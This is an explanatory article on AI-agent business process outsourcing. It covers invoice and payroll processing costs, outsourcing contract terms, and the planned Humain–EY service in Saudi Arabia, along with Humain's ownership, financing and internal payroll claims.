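# Humain and EY's planned AI-native outsourcing service in Saudi Arabia

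## What business process outsourcing is and what AI agents change in it

In business process outsourcing (BPO), one company pays another to run a recurring office function, such as payroll, bookkeeping or customer support. The provider supplies the staff, software and daily management, often from a country with lower wages. Providers have begun to give part of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. Humain, an AI company founded by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans to develop an outsourcing service that uses such agents in the Kingdom with EY, an accounting and consulting network.

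Much outsourced finance work is transactional, such as paying suppliers, billing customers and running payroll. Companies also outsource work that needs more judgment, such as budgeting or regulatory reporting. In ISG's *2026 Business Process Outsourcing Study* (2026), a survey of 250 executives at large companies in the Americas and Europe, cost savings ranked first among the reasons for outsourcing, ahead of efficiency, capacity and access to expertise. For years those savings came largely from wage differences between countries. AI agents offer another way to save by reducing the hours of human work per case, which in principle lets a provider compete from a country where wages are not low.

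### What a contract settles

Private BPO contracts rarely become public, but the guidance to the UK government's *Model Services Contract* (2025), a template for complex services worth more than £20 million, shows how the parts of such a contract fit together. The buyer starts with the scope, a detailed description of the services it wants. A vague description can lead the provider to misread the requirement, and then to price and staff the wrong job.

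The contract also sets service levels, which are numerical targets such as the share of invoices paid on time. Each month that the provider misses a target, it receives service points, which convert into service credits, or deductions from its bill. The parties cap the credits in advance, and the buyer gets no other money for an ordinary miss. But if the provider falls below a second, lower threshold on half of the key targets in a month, the buyer may withhold that month's entire service charge.

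The template sets a separate cap on liability for larger failures. In any year after the first, a provider owes at most 150% of the previous year's charges for ordinary breaches and 200% for wilful ones, with another limit for lost or exposed data. A provider that earns £2 million a year from a client therefore owes at most £3 million for a year's ordinary breaches, even if the client lost more.

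The Cabinet Office's *Risk Allocation and Pricing Approaches guidance note* distinguishes payment for inputs, outputs and outcomes. In BPO, an input price is a rate per worker or per hour, and an output price is a rate per transaction, such as each invoice processed. An outcome price is paid for a finished result, such as a correct payslip, however many people or hours it took. Transactions and outcomes can be hard to tell apart, and the difference depends on whether the provider still gets paid when the payslip is wrong.

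### One invoice, by hand and by agents

When a supplier emails an invoice for 40 office chairs, a clerk in accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers, types the invoice number, date, amounts and tax into the accounting system. The clerk then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, a check called a three-way match. Next, the clerk codes the invoice by assigning the cost to a ledger account (furniture), a department and a tax code. The manager who holds the budget approves the invoice, and it goes into the next payment run.

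Now suppose the warehouse recorded only 38 chairs. The clerk cannot finish the case and has to write to the warehouse, and perhaps the supplier, and wait. Such a case is called an exception. Exceptions were the expensive part of this work long before anyone tried using agents for it. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) found that an average of 18.4% of invoices were exceptions, and that the average invoice cost $9.84 and took 8.2 days to process. In the best fifth of departments, which Ardent Partners selects for low cost and speed, exception rates were 47% lower than in the other departments and costs per invoice were 79% lower.

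An agent-run process goes through the same steps, often with a separate agent for each. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes how one such system reads an invoice. A language model extracts the fields and gives each a confidence score. Ordinary program rules then check that subtotal and tax add up to the total, that the tax rate is legal and that the invoice date precedes the due date. A document that fails a check, or scores below a threshold usually set between 80% and 90%, goes to a person. On 100 test documents, a model working directly from the PDF got 60% completely right. The full chain with automated checks reached 92.5%, and human review raised that to 98.5%. The sample is small, and Gosmar works for Tesisquare, whose engineers helped build the system, but it is plausible that much of the gain came from ordinary engineering around the model and a smaller part from human review.

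For the next step, matching, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one agent that compares invoice and order within tolerances, another that proposes ledger codes from earlier invoices when there is no order, and a third that handles missing delivery records. For the chairs, this third agent would look for a later delivery, prompt the warehouse to record it, or suggest another way to settle the case. If none of that works, the case goes to a person. Agents can shorten the search for an answer, but they cannot supply missing goods such as the two chairs, so a good part of the old exception rate will remain whatever software is used.

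A person may need to approve an agent's work even when nothing is wrong. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must approve or correct the work before it takes effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule, under which the agent passes a case to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Applied strictly, this rule sends every payment to a person, because money is hard to recover once sent. A company can relax the rule by having a manager approve payments in batches, which saves time but means that nobody looks closely at any single invoice.

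An agent's error is worse when it is never flagged as an exception. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a $45,000 consulting invoice that matched its purchase order exactly. Company policy required the procurement department to review anything above $25,000, but the agent followed an outdated written procedure that set the limit at $50,000. The supplier's record was flagged for procurement review, and the order showed that procurement's approval was still pending. The agent ignored both because its procedure did not include checking them. An experienced clerk might have known the new limit from talking to colleagues, which is how finance teams learn much of what they know. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working agents, the model has to build an invoice screener without seeing the decision rule, which it must learn by questioning the customer.

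### What "AI-native" means

"AI-native" is a sales term with no agreed test. It usually describes a process designed from the start for agents to do most of the work, while people handle exceptions and approvals. The alternative is to add AI to single tasks in a process built for people. For example, if a company buys a tool that reads invoices, the clerk types less but still opens every invoice. In an AI-native process, most invoices would go from inbox to payment without anyone opening them, which the industry calls straight-through processing. A buyer can therefore usefully ask what share of cases the provider closes without human involvement, and how many of those later prove wrong.

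Agents may not yet be able to do "most of the work", judging by sellers' own numbers. PwC's *Agentic-first GBS* uses a related term, "agentic-first", for an approach in which agents carry out routine tasks while people supervise and make the high-risk decisions. PwC, which sells this kind of redesign, estimates that agents can now do 25% to 40% of the tasks that companies often send to their global business services, the shared centres that run office functions for a whole group. Adoption is also uneven. In ISG's survey, 58% of respondents described their industry-specific outsourcing as manual or labour-led, and 6% had reached what the survey called AI-first outcomes.

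### What a case costs

A simple formula shows where the money goes:

cost per case = a + (e + r)·h·w + u·L

Here *a* is the cost of software and computing for one case. The exception rate *e* is the share of all cases that the agent passes to a person, and *r* is the share of all cases that the agent finishes but a person still checks. A person spends time *h* on a case and earns a wage *w* per unit of time. *u* is the share of cases with an error that nobody catches before it takes effect, and *L* is the average loss from one such error.

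These figures are invented. A clerk who costs $18 an hour takes ten minutes per invoice, or $3.00. The clerk lets through errors on 1% of invoices, and each error costs $50. The reading tool costs 10 cents per invoice and cuts the clerk's time to six minutes. The agents cost 30 cents per invoice. They pass on 15% of invoices as exceptions, have another 5% checked, and let through errors on 2%.

| Cost per invoice (invented example) | By hand | Reading tool added | Run by agents |
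|---|---|---|---|
| Software and computing | $0.00 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| People's time | $3.00 | $1.80 | $0.60 |
| Uncaught errors | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Total | $3.50 | $2.40 | $1.90 |

The agents save $1.60 compared with the manual process, but the reading tool alone saves $1.10. The columns also show that the tool shortens the time a person spends on each case, while the agents reduce the number of cases a person sees.

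The comparison then depends mostly on the last term, uncaught errors. Each additional percentage point of uncaught errors adds fifty cents per invoice, while each additional point of exceptions adds three cents. The agents stop being cheaper than the manual process when uncaught errors reach 5.2%, and stop being cheaper than the reading tool at 3%. With errors held at 2%, the exception rate could rise from 15% to about 68% before the manual process became cheaper.

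A provider should therefore have a person check any invoice with more than a 6% chance of being wrong, since the check costs $3.00 and an error costs $50 (assuming the person catches the error). This only works if the agent's confidence is low on the invoices it gets wrong. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) measured the share of fields on business documents that a system could approve without human review while keeping errors among the approved fields to 5%. On DocILE, a public document collection, a model that reads images reached 0.3% at best. Extra checks and a comparison between two models raised the share to 28.1% on DocILE and to 68.4% on another collection, FATURA. An invoice has many fields, so the share of whole invoices that could safely skip review may well be smaller.

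Accuracy alone is a poor guide to this. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a cost model much like the first two terms above, but treated errors as a limit instead of a cost. The study tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to raise the combined accuracy of agent and reviewer to 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The work was clinical, and no finance department would accept 76%, but at $3.00 a review, that gap would come to about 29 cents a case.

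The formula allows ten minutes for an exception, the same as for any other invoice, though exceptions are probably harder. If exceptions and checks take 25 minutes each, the agents' cost rises to $2.80. The formula also omits supervision and setup, which is one reason the example's $3.50 is so far below the $9.84 average that Ardent Partners reported for a whole department. Gosmar and Zenezini project that 100,000 invoices a year would need 7 full-time workers with their system and 23 without it, a saving of 70%. That saving rests mainly on assumptions about overhead and hardly at all on the measured speed of the agents. They put manual processing at 120 seconds per invoice, which comes to roughly two workers' time for the year, but they assign 20 people to data entry and checking and attribute the difference to overhead.

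### Who gains and who carries the risk

A provider's incentive to automate depends on how the client pays. Lawyers Mottau and McNamara (2025) write in *AI agents* that providers price most outsourcing on some version of people costs plus a margin. If the $3.00 of clerk's time in the example is the provider's own cost and it adds 20%, it earns 60 cents per invoice. If agents cut the clerk's time to 60 cents' worth, the provider's margin falls by four fifths, to 12 cents, and it may also have to pay for the software. A provider might still automate for fear that a cheaper rival will take the contract at renewal, but the contract itself gives it little reason to. Mottau and McNamara report growing interest in gain-share pricing, in which the two sides split the savings, and say some providers ask clients to cover redundancy costs when agents replace the staff assigned to those clients.

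A price per finished result reverses the incentive. Suppose the client pays $2.00 for each correct invoice and the provider spends 90 cents of that on software and people. The provider keeps the rest, so it earns more by avoiding exceptions. If exceptions double to 30%, its cost rises to $1.35 while the client still pays $2.00. Forrester's *AI Is Redefining BPO* argues that per-worker pricing loses its relevance as AI takes over routine tasks, and reports that buyers are pushing for contracts that pay by result. The Cabinet Office expects providers to charge higher margins in return for the risk, and warns that several prominent government contracts went wrong because payment depended on things the supplier did not control. The same problem arises on a small scale with the invoice for the chairs if the client's warehouse staff forget to record deliveries, because the provider pays for the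 resulting exceptions.

Outcome-based pricing shifts less of the cost of errors to the provider than of the cost of exceptions. If an invoice error costs the client $50, refusing to pay the $2.00 fee recovers only 4% of the loss. The provider bears the rest only if the contract makes it liable, and only up to the liability cap. If nobody notices the error, the client pays the fee and bears the loss too. The client therefore needs to check samples of the work itself, but 56% of the executives ISG surveyed said they lacked the in-house skills to govern AI-enabled outsourcing effectively.

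## What Humain and EY announced

On 1 October 2026, Humain and EY MENA, EY's Middle East and North Africa practice, announced that they would develop an outsourcing service in Saudi Arabia. CairoScene's *HUMAIN & EY to Develop Saudi Arabia’s First AI-Native BPO Service* (2026) reports that Humain will supply the computing infrastructure and agent technology. EY will supply expertise in functions such as finance and tax, industry knowledge, and help bringing the service to market.

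The companies want agents, conventional automation, data analysis and human staff to handle whole processes. For the invoice for 40 chairs, the client would forward the supplier's email and the provider would do the rest, up to the payment run. The companies say they aim to reduce complexity, raise productivity and make better use of technology that clients have already paid for. CairoScene reports no target figure for any of these aims. The last aim suggests that the agents would work inside a client's existing accounting and personnel systems, though that is an inference.

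The service builds on HUMAIN ONE, Humain's platform for running AI agents across a company's office functions. CairoScene lists payroll, knowledge management and workplace productivity among its current uses. Payroll is probably the easiest function to offer first, because Humain already runs its own payroll on the platform. Two months after the announcement, neither company appears to have named a client or a launch date.

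In Arab News' *PIF’s Humain, EY to develop Saudi Arabia’s first AI-native outsourcing service* (2026), "first" is the two companies' own description. It is hard to test, partly because "AI-native" has no agreed meaning and partly because a rival could launch before the planned service does. A loose definition would include earlier services. CNTXT, a Riyadh company that joined Humain in November 2026, already sold AI and managed technology services, running some of its clients' systems, though this was outsourcing of technology rather than payroll or bookkeeping. The claim would be false if an outsourcer in the Kingdom already ran, say, a customer support line mostly with AI agents. CairoScene's account includes no comparison with existing providers that would rule this out.

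### Two versions of the 2025 agreement

Humain and EY had announced an agreement a year earlier. Humain launched HUMAIN ONE on 28 October 2025, and The National (2025) listed EY as a launch partner. Other partners included Groq, which hosts Humain's models on its hardware in Dammam, and Replit, a coding company. *HUMAIN, EY partner to advance AI Transformation in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2025) reported the EY agreement the day after the launch, based on an official press release. EY (2025) published its own version on 6 November. Humain's text is still available on Zawya, a business news site, and shares most of its sentences with EY's, so the changes are easy to find.

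| | Humain's text | EY's text |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies announce | a "landmark strategic partnership" | an "ambition" |
| EY's side of the deal | EY, "a global leader in professional services" | EY MENA, "a leader in professional services" |
| Who "will explore" the redesign of EY's tools | "The collaboration" | "EY" |
| Who aims to offer the result to clients | "the partnership" | "HUMAIN" |
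| What EY's innovation chief says EY does | "we can help governments and enterprises" | "EY teams are helping HUMAIN" |

Humain's text uses "partnership" or "partnerships" four times, and EY's never does. EY gave no reason, but one may be auditor independence rules, which bar an audit firm from business ties that would leave it sharing its client's interests. Press offices also routinely tone down each other's wording, so the difference is weak evidence on its own. But the changes are all consistent with each other. In EY's version, a regional practice supplies tools to Humain, and Humain sells the result.

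The versions agree on how far the work had got. Both open with a promise to integrate EY's AI products into HUMAIN ONE. Both then say only that the parties "will explore" how to redesign those products as agents on the platform, on top of ALLAM, Humain's Arabic-first language model. In late 2025, then, the parties had agreed to find out whether and how the tools would work as agents. They named six functions to start with:

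- human resources, including recruitment, background checks and skills training
- tax and zakat, the Islamic levy that Saudi-owned companies pay
- accounting and audit, through a tool called the Virtual Internal Auditor
- risk management and governance, including checks on customers' identities
- corporate development, which means finding, negotiating and valuing acquisitions
- financial due diligence and valuation

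This list fits outsourcing only in part. Tax filings and background checks suit it because they recur in similar form and a provider can charge for each one. Acquisitions are rare and varied, and companies usually hire advisers for them. Under accounting, both texts list "streamlined oversight", which means checking the books rather than keeping them. Neither list includes payroll, paying suppliers or customer support, which are staples of outsourcing. The 2026 plan therefore needs more than the 2025 tools, even if EY has finished redesigning all six sets. CairoScene lists uses of HUMAIN ONE, but none is clearly one of the 2025 tools.

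Both texts also promise efficiency improvements "measured in multiples", but give no baseline or measurement. PwC estimates that agents can do 25% to 40% of the tasks in shared service centres. If every task takes equal time and supervising the agents takes none, the same staff could handle 1.3 to 1.7 times as much work, which is less than double.

### EY among Humain's partners

EY is one of several consultancies that work with Humain. On 20 May, HUMAIN (2026) announced a collaboration with McKinsey, "one of its partners", to help Saudi organisations turn early AI experiments into measurable improvements in performance. Four days later, Ismail (2026) reported a third alliance in *HUMAIN, Accenture partner to scale AI adoption across Saudi Arabia*. Accenture is to help Humain expand among government entities and large companies as they move from pilot programmes to full use.

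In all three arrangements, Humain provides the infrastructure and models, and the consultancy provides knowledge of clients and their industries. Under the EY plan, the client would hand over the process itself, whereas the McKinsey and Accenture deals, as announced, help clients change how they work. That difference may not last, because Accenture already runs outsourced processes for companies around the world. It could offer much the same service on Humain's technology unless EY has negotiated exclusive rights, and there is no public sign that EY has.

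Humain also reaches companies through larger technology firms. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* describes an expanded partnership with Amazon in May 2026 to promote HUMAIN ONE worldwide, and one with Microsoft in August that makes ALLAM available through Microsoft's AI products. The EY service is therefore one of many sales channels for Humain, and the company could drop it without much harm to the rest of its business.

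### What the companies have not settled in public

CairoScene's account doesn't include a price or the basis on which customers would be charged. Charging per finished result suits a plan built around AI agents better than charging per worker, but Humain and EY have not publicly committed to either.

CairoScene mentions "human expertise" but does not make clear whether the people handling exceptions would work for Humain, EY or a third company. EY MENA has more than 8,000 people across 14 countries, many of them accountants and consultants, who cost more than clerks. In the invented invoice example, clerks at $18 an hour add 60 cents per invoice to the agent-run process, for a total of $1.90. Staff at $60 an hour would add $2.00, bringing the total to $3.30, close to the $3.50 for doing everything by hand. A service of this kind probably needs cheaper staff for ordinary exceptions and EY's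 specialists for the few that need them.

The client could sign a contract with Humain, with EY MENA, with a joint company, or with each of them separately. Humain seems the most likely. CairoScene writes that Humain "has engaged EY", the usual wording for hiring an adviser, and EY's 2025 press release described Humain as the provider of the solutions. This is an inference from a news summary and an older press release. If EY did sign, the client would presumably deal with a regional firm rather than the worldwide network, since EY's member firms are separate legal entities and its global company does not serve clients, according to EY's notice.

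Whichever company signs the contract with the client is the first to answer for mistakes. Suppose Humain signs, the client pays it $2 million a year, and Humain pays EY $400,000 of that for tax expertise. EY supplies a wrong tax rule, the agents apply it for months, and the client loses $2.5 million. If both contracts cap liability at 150% of annual charges, as the UK template does for ordinary breaches, Humain owes the client the full $2.5 million but can recover only $600,000 from EY. Humain bears the remaining $1.9 million of the loss from EY's error. The client has less reason to care how the two divide the loss if one of them clearly owes all of it. Signing two contracts would be riskier for the client, because Humain could then blame EY's rule while EY blamed the agent that applied it.

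### Humain's owners and money

On 12 May 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced the launch of Humain, a company founded by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. According to Arab News, Humain set out to cover every stage of AI, from data centres to models and office software, and most of its large deals since have been about computing. The day after the launch, it announced a project with the chipmaker Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts of data centres and an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon.

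PIF now owns 51% of Humain, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, owns 49%. PIF (2025) announced a non-binding term sheet with Aramco on the same day that Humain launched HUMAIN ONE. The deal closed about a year later, on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). According to the press release accompanying Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco's contribution is about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets. The cash alone would value Humain at about $5.3 billion, which is a minimum because the release doesn't give a value for the assets.

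For Aramco the sum is small. Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026) gives its adjusted net income for the third quarter as $31.2 billion, so the cash amounts to about eight days' profit. For Humain it is one of several sources of money, which are at very different stages:

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco's cash contribution | about $2.6 billion | due during 2026; deal closed in November |
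| Financing deals with Infra | $667 million | signed by November 2026 |
| Framework with the National Infrastructure Fund | up to $1.2 billion | non-binding when announced |
| Fund for Saudi data centres | $2.5 billion at first | planned in September 2026 |
| Financing package for data centres | at least $5.33 billion | Goldman Sachs advising, as of May 2026 |

The amounts cannot be added into a total because some may overlap. Infra is the short name of the National Infrastructure Fund, so the agreements in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) may be a first firm part of the framework described in TRENDS MENA's *Saudi’s Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure*. The last two items, from Arab News' history of the company, which cites Bloomberg and Reuters, may also overlap. All the financing except Aramco's is for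 data centres and related infrastructure, and neither Humain nor EY has published a budget for the outsourcing service.

Humain also spends on things other than data centres. In February 2026, it announced a $3 billion investment in xAI, an American AI developer, which was more than Aramco's total cash contribution. It later exchanged the stake for shares in SpaceX.

Humain does not appear to have published its revenue or losses, so outsiders cannot tell how much it earns from customers or whether office software contributes noticeably. A share listing would change this. In early September 2026 the chief executive, Tareq Amin, advertised for a team to prepare one, and Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, reports that he aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Martin adds that PIF, which is short of cash and has falling returns, has pressed the companies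 it created to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, that a listing would bring permanent capital and audited accounts. He also saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would still have most of its construction spending ahead of it.

Three days after the Aramco deal closed, Humain announced that CNTXT had joined it. CNTXT started in 2022 and sells cloud, data, AI and cybersecurity services to companies and public bodies. Wamda's *HUMAIN acquires Saudi tech firm CNTXT to expand enterprise AI services* (2026) calls the deal an acquisition, although the parties disclosed neither the price nor the ownership structure. Humain gets CNTXT's staff, products and customers, and described a path for those customers from first planning to "ongoing managed services". The deal matters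 for the EY plan because an outsourcing service needs people to connect software to clients' systems and keep it running. This link is an inference, since neither company's published remarks on the CNTXT deal mention EY.

### Why a seller of computing might run office work

Humain's planned data centres are very large for its home market. In September, Hancock reported a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Two months later, the release on the Aramco deal gave a figure of 3 gigawatts, more than six times the Kingdom's total data centre capacity in early 2026. Humain will need customers for this capacity, and Hancock notes that long-term ones may be hard to secure. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon had to move its customers' work to other regions.

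Humain is already trying to create demand for Saudi computing. Amin said that its planned venture fund, which could exceed $10 billion, would invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres or to employing people in the Kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates described this to Hancock as industrial policy meant "to pull demand onto Saudi compute". Humain also has a packaged computing system for smaller customers, which Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes as a way for companies new to AI to start without paying for a large installation. An outsourcing service could also create demand, since Humain's machines would process every invoice or payslip that a client hands over.

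But office work such as payroll and bookkeeping uses too little computing to fill gigawatts of data centres, so this cannot be the main reason. In the invented example, software and computing cost 30 cents per invoice. At that rate, even 100 million invoices a year would bring in only $30 million, or 1.2% of the $2.5 billion Humain wants to raise for its first data centre fund.

A more plausible reason is that a finished result sells for more than the computing behind it. In the same example, the client pays $2.00 for each correct invoice, nearly seven times the 30 cents, although the provider then has to pay for people and exceptions. A client that has handed over its payroll is also slow to leave, because moving it to another provider is risky and tedious. That steady revenue would help before a listing. Arab News also says the 2029 date gives Humain time to build a longer operating record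 to show investors.

Amin gives his own reason in Zawya's *HUMAIN CEO says AI success depends on execution*, where he cites an MIT report for the claim that 90% to 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail, and blames "mindset and execution" and almost never the technology. Amin sells the technology, so he has an interest in this diagnosis. If he is right, selling more software to the same companies would not help much, but taking over the whole process might. The provider would then have to redesign the work itself, and Humain, barely a year and a half old, has had little time to learn how other companies do their accounts. EY's expertise would fill part of that gap.

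Services also have a drawback for a company that hopes to attract investors as a technology business, because they need more staff as they grow and each new client brings its own systems and exceptions. Humain would presumably prefer EY or another company to employ most of those people, which may be one reason it has a partner.

### Companies owned by the state as first clients

No client is public. The best guess is that the first will be companies and agencies that belong to the Saudi state. PIF controls Humain and holds stakes in many large Saudi companies, which gives Humain an introduction that a foreign outsourcer would lack. The 2025 agreement was aimed at both public and private organisations in the Kingdom, the Accenture alliance targets government entities among others, and CNTXT brings existing public-sector customers. According to the Alvarez & Marsal research that Hancock cites,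 the government has a cloud-first policy for public bodies, backed by laws on data protection and control of data. This favours a provider whose machines are in the country.

Aramco is an obvious potential customer, but neither it nor Humain has announced that it will use the outsourcing service. Aramco expects to use Humain's infrastructure and services, but the applications it describes are industrial. Using AI in oil fields and refineries does not imply that it plans to outsource payroll or accounts. Aramco could still try the service in a subsidiary, and as a 49% owner it would gain from Humain's success.

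EY's audit work may also shorten the list of potential clients. Independence rules could stop EY MENA from helping to run the books of companies it audits, and big audit firms tend to have large state-owned companies as clients.

Contracts with state-owned companies would give the service a large volume of work and a chance to find its mistakes among friendly clients. They would do less to reduce Humain's reliance on the state, which PIF wants, since much of the money would still come from the state, as fees instead of capital. They would also be weak evidence of quality, because a company with the same owner as its provider may have reasons to sign and stay that are unrelated to the price or the error rate. If a private company chose Humain and EY over an established outsourcer and renewed the contract after a year or two, that would be better evidence that the service works.

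## HUMAIN ONE and Humain's own payroll

Humain's own payroll is the closest thing to a working example of the service it plans with EY. In September 2025, Tareq Amin said an AI agent had taken over work that used to need 11 people. Judging that claim requires knowing roughly what the software does and what a Saudi payroll involves.

### A leave request in four layers

Capterra's *HUMAIN ONE Software Review 2026*, a listing on a software comparison site, describes the platform as four layers. The lowest is cloud infrastructure hosted in Saudi Arabia. The second is the system of record, the database a company treats as the correct version of its staff files, contracts and accounts. The third is an orchestration layer that coordinates the agents. Users see only the top layer, an interface for chat, meetings, tasks and search.

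Amin likes to use the example of an employee who asks for a holiday next week. The employee types or speaks the request in Arabic or English. The orchestration layer classifies it as a leave request and passes it to an agent called the Leave Manager, which looks up the leave policy and the employee's remaining days in the system of record. If the policy requires approval, the agent asks the employee's manager before recording the leave. If the leave is unpaid, another agent, the Payroll Manager, has to reduce that month's salary. Humain has not published the sequence in this detail, so some of it is inferred from what each layer is for.

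HUMAIN (2025) also listed agents in its launch release for expenses and travel, recruitment, and employees' questions about policies and payslips. A Contract Manager drafts confidentiality agreements and handles their approval and digital signature. Zawya reported that Humain had more than 150 agents working internally by early 2026. The number is hard to interpret because what companies count as an agent may range from software that runs a payroll to software that only books a meeting room.

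The system of record matters more for outsourcing. At launch, Humain's own system of record was live only for human resources, and the company was still developing versions for procurement and finance. Payroll therefore relies on the most finished part of the platform, while bookkeeping and supplier payments would need parts that did not yet exist in late 2025. Clients can also keep their existing systems and connect HUMAIN ONE to them.

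Capterra lists HUMAIN ONE's controls as a central console for managing users, a single company login, and role-based permissions. It also lists agents that pause for human input at key steps and hand over tasks they aren't confident about or authorized to do. The description of these agent features looks like Capterra's standard text for this type of product, so it is weak evidence of how HUMAIN ONE behaves. In July 2026 the listing had no user reviews to check the description against.

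Humain does not appear to have published which payroll steps need a person's approval. Two obvious candidates are changes to an employee's bank details, which fraudsters often request, and the release of the month's payments. Ideally, a different person would approve each.

### The models behind the agents

ALLAM is the only model named in the launch release, though the release refers to "models" in the plural and places all of them on Groq's machines in Dammam. Amin has since acknowledged ALLAM's limits, telling Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that Humain trained it on about 4,000 graphics processors, compared with hundreds of thousands at OpenAI. He said the work taught his team how such models function. Reflection AI, an American developer, is helping Humain improve ALLAM. In the short term, Amin is relying on open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its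 own machines.

One of these may be humain-m3. Humain commissioned it from the Chinese developer MiniMax and released it in early September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. According to GDN Online, the model has 428 billion parameters and was further trained on more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of Arabic text. It had the highest average score among the leading models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. But Humain released it as a research preview, before safety training was complete, through HUMAIN Node, its model-access service for developers and companies. The announcement does not say that HUMAIN ONE runs on it.

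No public account of the outsourcing service appears to name its model either. ALLAM is the obvious guess because the 2025 agreement with EY was to build on it, but Amin's later remarks suggest that Humain would switch if an open model worked better. A client should expect a switch at some point in a contract of several years. The client could require the provider to test each new model on a few hundred of the client's own past cases before switching. Arabic benchmarks would be a poor substitute, since many payroll mistakes come from wrong records and misapplied rules rather than misread Arabic.

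### A payroll month in Saudi Arabia

A payroll run begins with each employee's contract, nationality, bank account and wage as registered with the General Organization for Social Insurance (GOSI), the state body that runs pensions and unemployment cover. The employer then adds the month's changes, such as new staff, leavers, raises, overtime and unpaid leave. Employers usually set a cut-off date, after which changes wait until the next month.

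The next step is social insurance. GOSI charges contributions on basic pay and housing allowance, up to a monthly ceiling of 45,000 riyals (SAR), or $12,000, and excludes items such as a transport allowance. The payslip below is for an invented Saudi engineer who was insured before July 2024. It uses the 2025 rates of 9.75% from the employee and 11.75% from the employer, which an employer should check against GOSI's current table.

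| One month's payslip | SAR |
|---|---|
| Basic pay | 10,000.00 |
| Housing allowance | 2,500.00 |
| Transport allowance | 1,000.00 |
| Gross pay | 13,500.00 |
| Employee's contribution (9.75% of 12,500) | −1,218.75 |
| Net pay | 12,281.25 |
| Employer's contribution (11.75% of 12,500) | 1,468.75 |
| Total cost to the employer | 14,968.75 |

Saudi Arabia does not tax wages, so there is no income tax line. The difficulty is applying the right rule to each person. A foreign engineer on the same pay would take home the full SAR 13,500, and the employer would pay 2%, or SAR 250, for injury cover. A Saudi engineer who first joined the scheme after early July 2024 comes under a newer law, which raises the pension contribution by half a percentage point each July until it reaches 11%. On that schedule, the employee's total rate has been 10.75% since July 2026, which leaves net pay of SAR 12,156.25,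 a third amount for the same job and salary.

The employer then sends its bank a file listing each account and amount, and the bank pays the salaries. The employer also has to file a record of the payments under the Wage Protection System, through a platform called Mudad. The labour ministry uses the system to compare what workers received with their registered wages. If a worker received less, the employer has to give a reason, such as unpaid leave. An employer that fails repeatedly can lose access to ministry services, including work permits.

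Corrections come last and can take disproportionately long. If the employer left out overtime, it can pay the difference at once or with the next salary. An overpayment is harder to correct, because the employer has to recover money that the worker may already have spent, and labour law limits deductions from a single salary.

Zawya gives the fullest account of how Humain's platform handles these steps. The platform connects to Saudi banks and to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for transfers. It runs the payroll, audits it and flags variances. Amin said, "Everything is auditable. Everything is automated." Zawya does not mention social insurance or wage-protection filing. Humain has to do both for its own staff, but it is unclear whether the agents or a person does them.

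Flagging variances presumably means comparing each payslip with earlier ones. That would catch a salary that doubled because someone typed an extra digit in an allowance, but it is much less useful for catching repeated mistakes. If the agent had missed the July 2026 increase for the engineer under the newer law, the payslip would look exactly like June's and the comparison would not flag it, even though the deduction was SAR 62.50 too low. If the agent had applied the increase correctly, the comparison might have flagged every affected employee. Checking total deductions against GOSI's monthly bill would catch the missed increase, so clients have reason to ask whether the service does that.

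### From 11 people to one

The earliest public version of the claim appears to be Amin's speech at the chipmaker Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii, where Humain launched a laptop built around HUMAIN ONE. In TechFinitive's *Humain Horizon Pro PC*, Amin recalls that the payroll department had many consultants and employees, and that Humain went from 11 people to "an AI agent that runs the entire company HR system". In the quoted remarks, he moves from payroll to all of human resources and does not mention anyone who stayed.

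Two other accounts differ. Ali writes in *Inside HUMAIN* that payroll once required 11 employees and now runs with one person supported by an agent. *Humain's Horizon Pro*, from the market research firm IDC, reports the company's claim that it cut all of human resources, not just payroll, from 11 staff to one plus the agent. All the accounts seem to rely on what Humain said, and none describes an outside check. One remaining employee is more believable than none, since somebody has to deal with exceptions.

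The difference between payroll and human resources matters more, because human resources also covers recruitment, contracts, training and complaints. If 11 people did all of that, an outsourcing client can learn little about payroll from the comparison, because nobody knows how many of them worked on it. It would also be strange for one person to do all the non-payroll work at a company growing as fast as Humain.

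None of the accounts names the employer of the 11 people. TechFinitive introduces the story as something Amin did when he became Humain's chief executive, so they probably worked for Humain or a business it absorbed. Humain's founders built the company from existing AI operations and investments, including assets associated with Aramco and its technology arm, Aramco Digital. A company built that way might start with two or three payroll teams and consultants to merge their systems. It would need fewer people once the systems were merged, with or without AI. This is a guess, but Amin's mention of consultants fits it.

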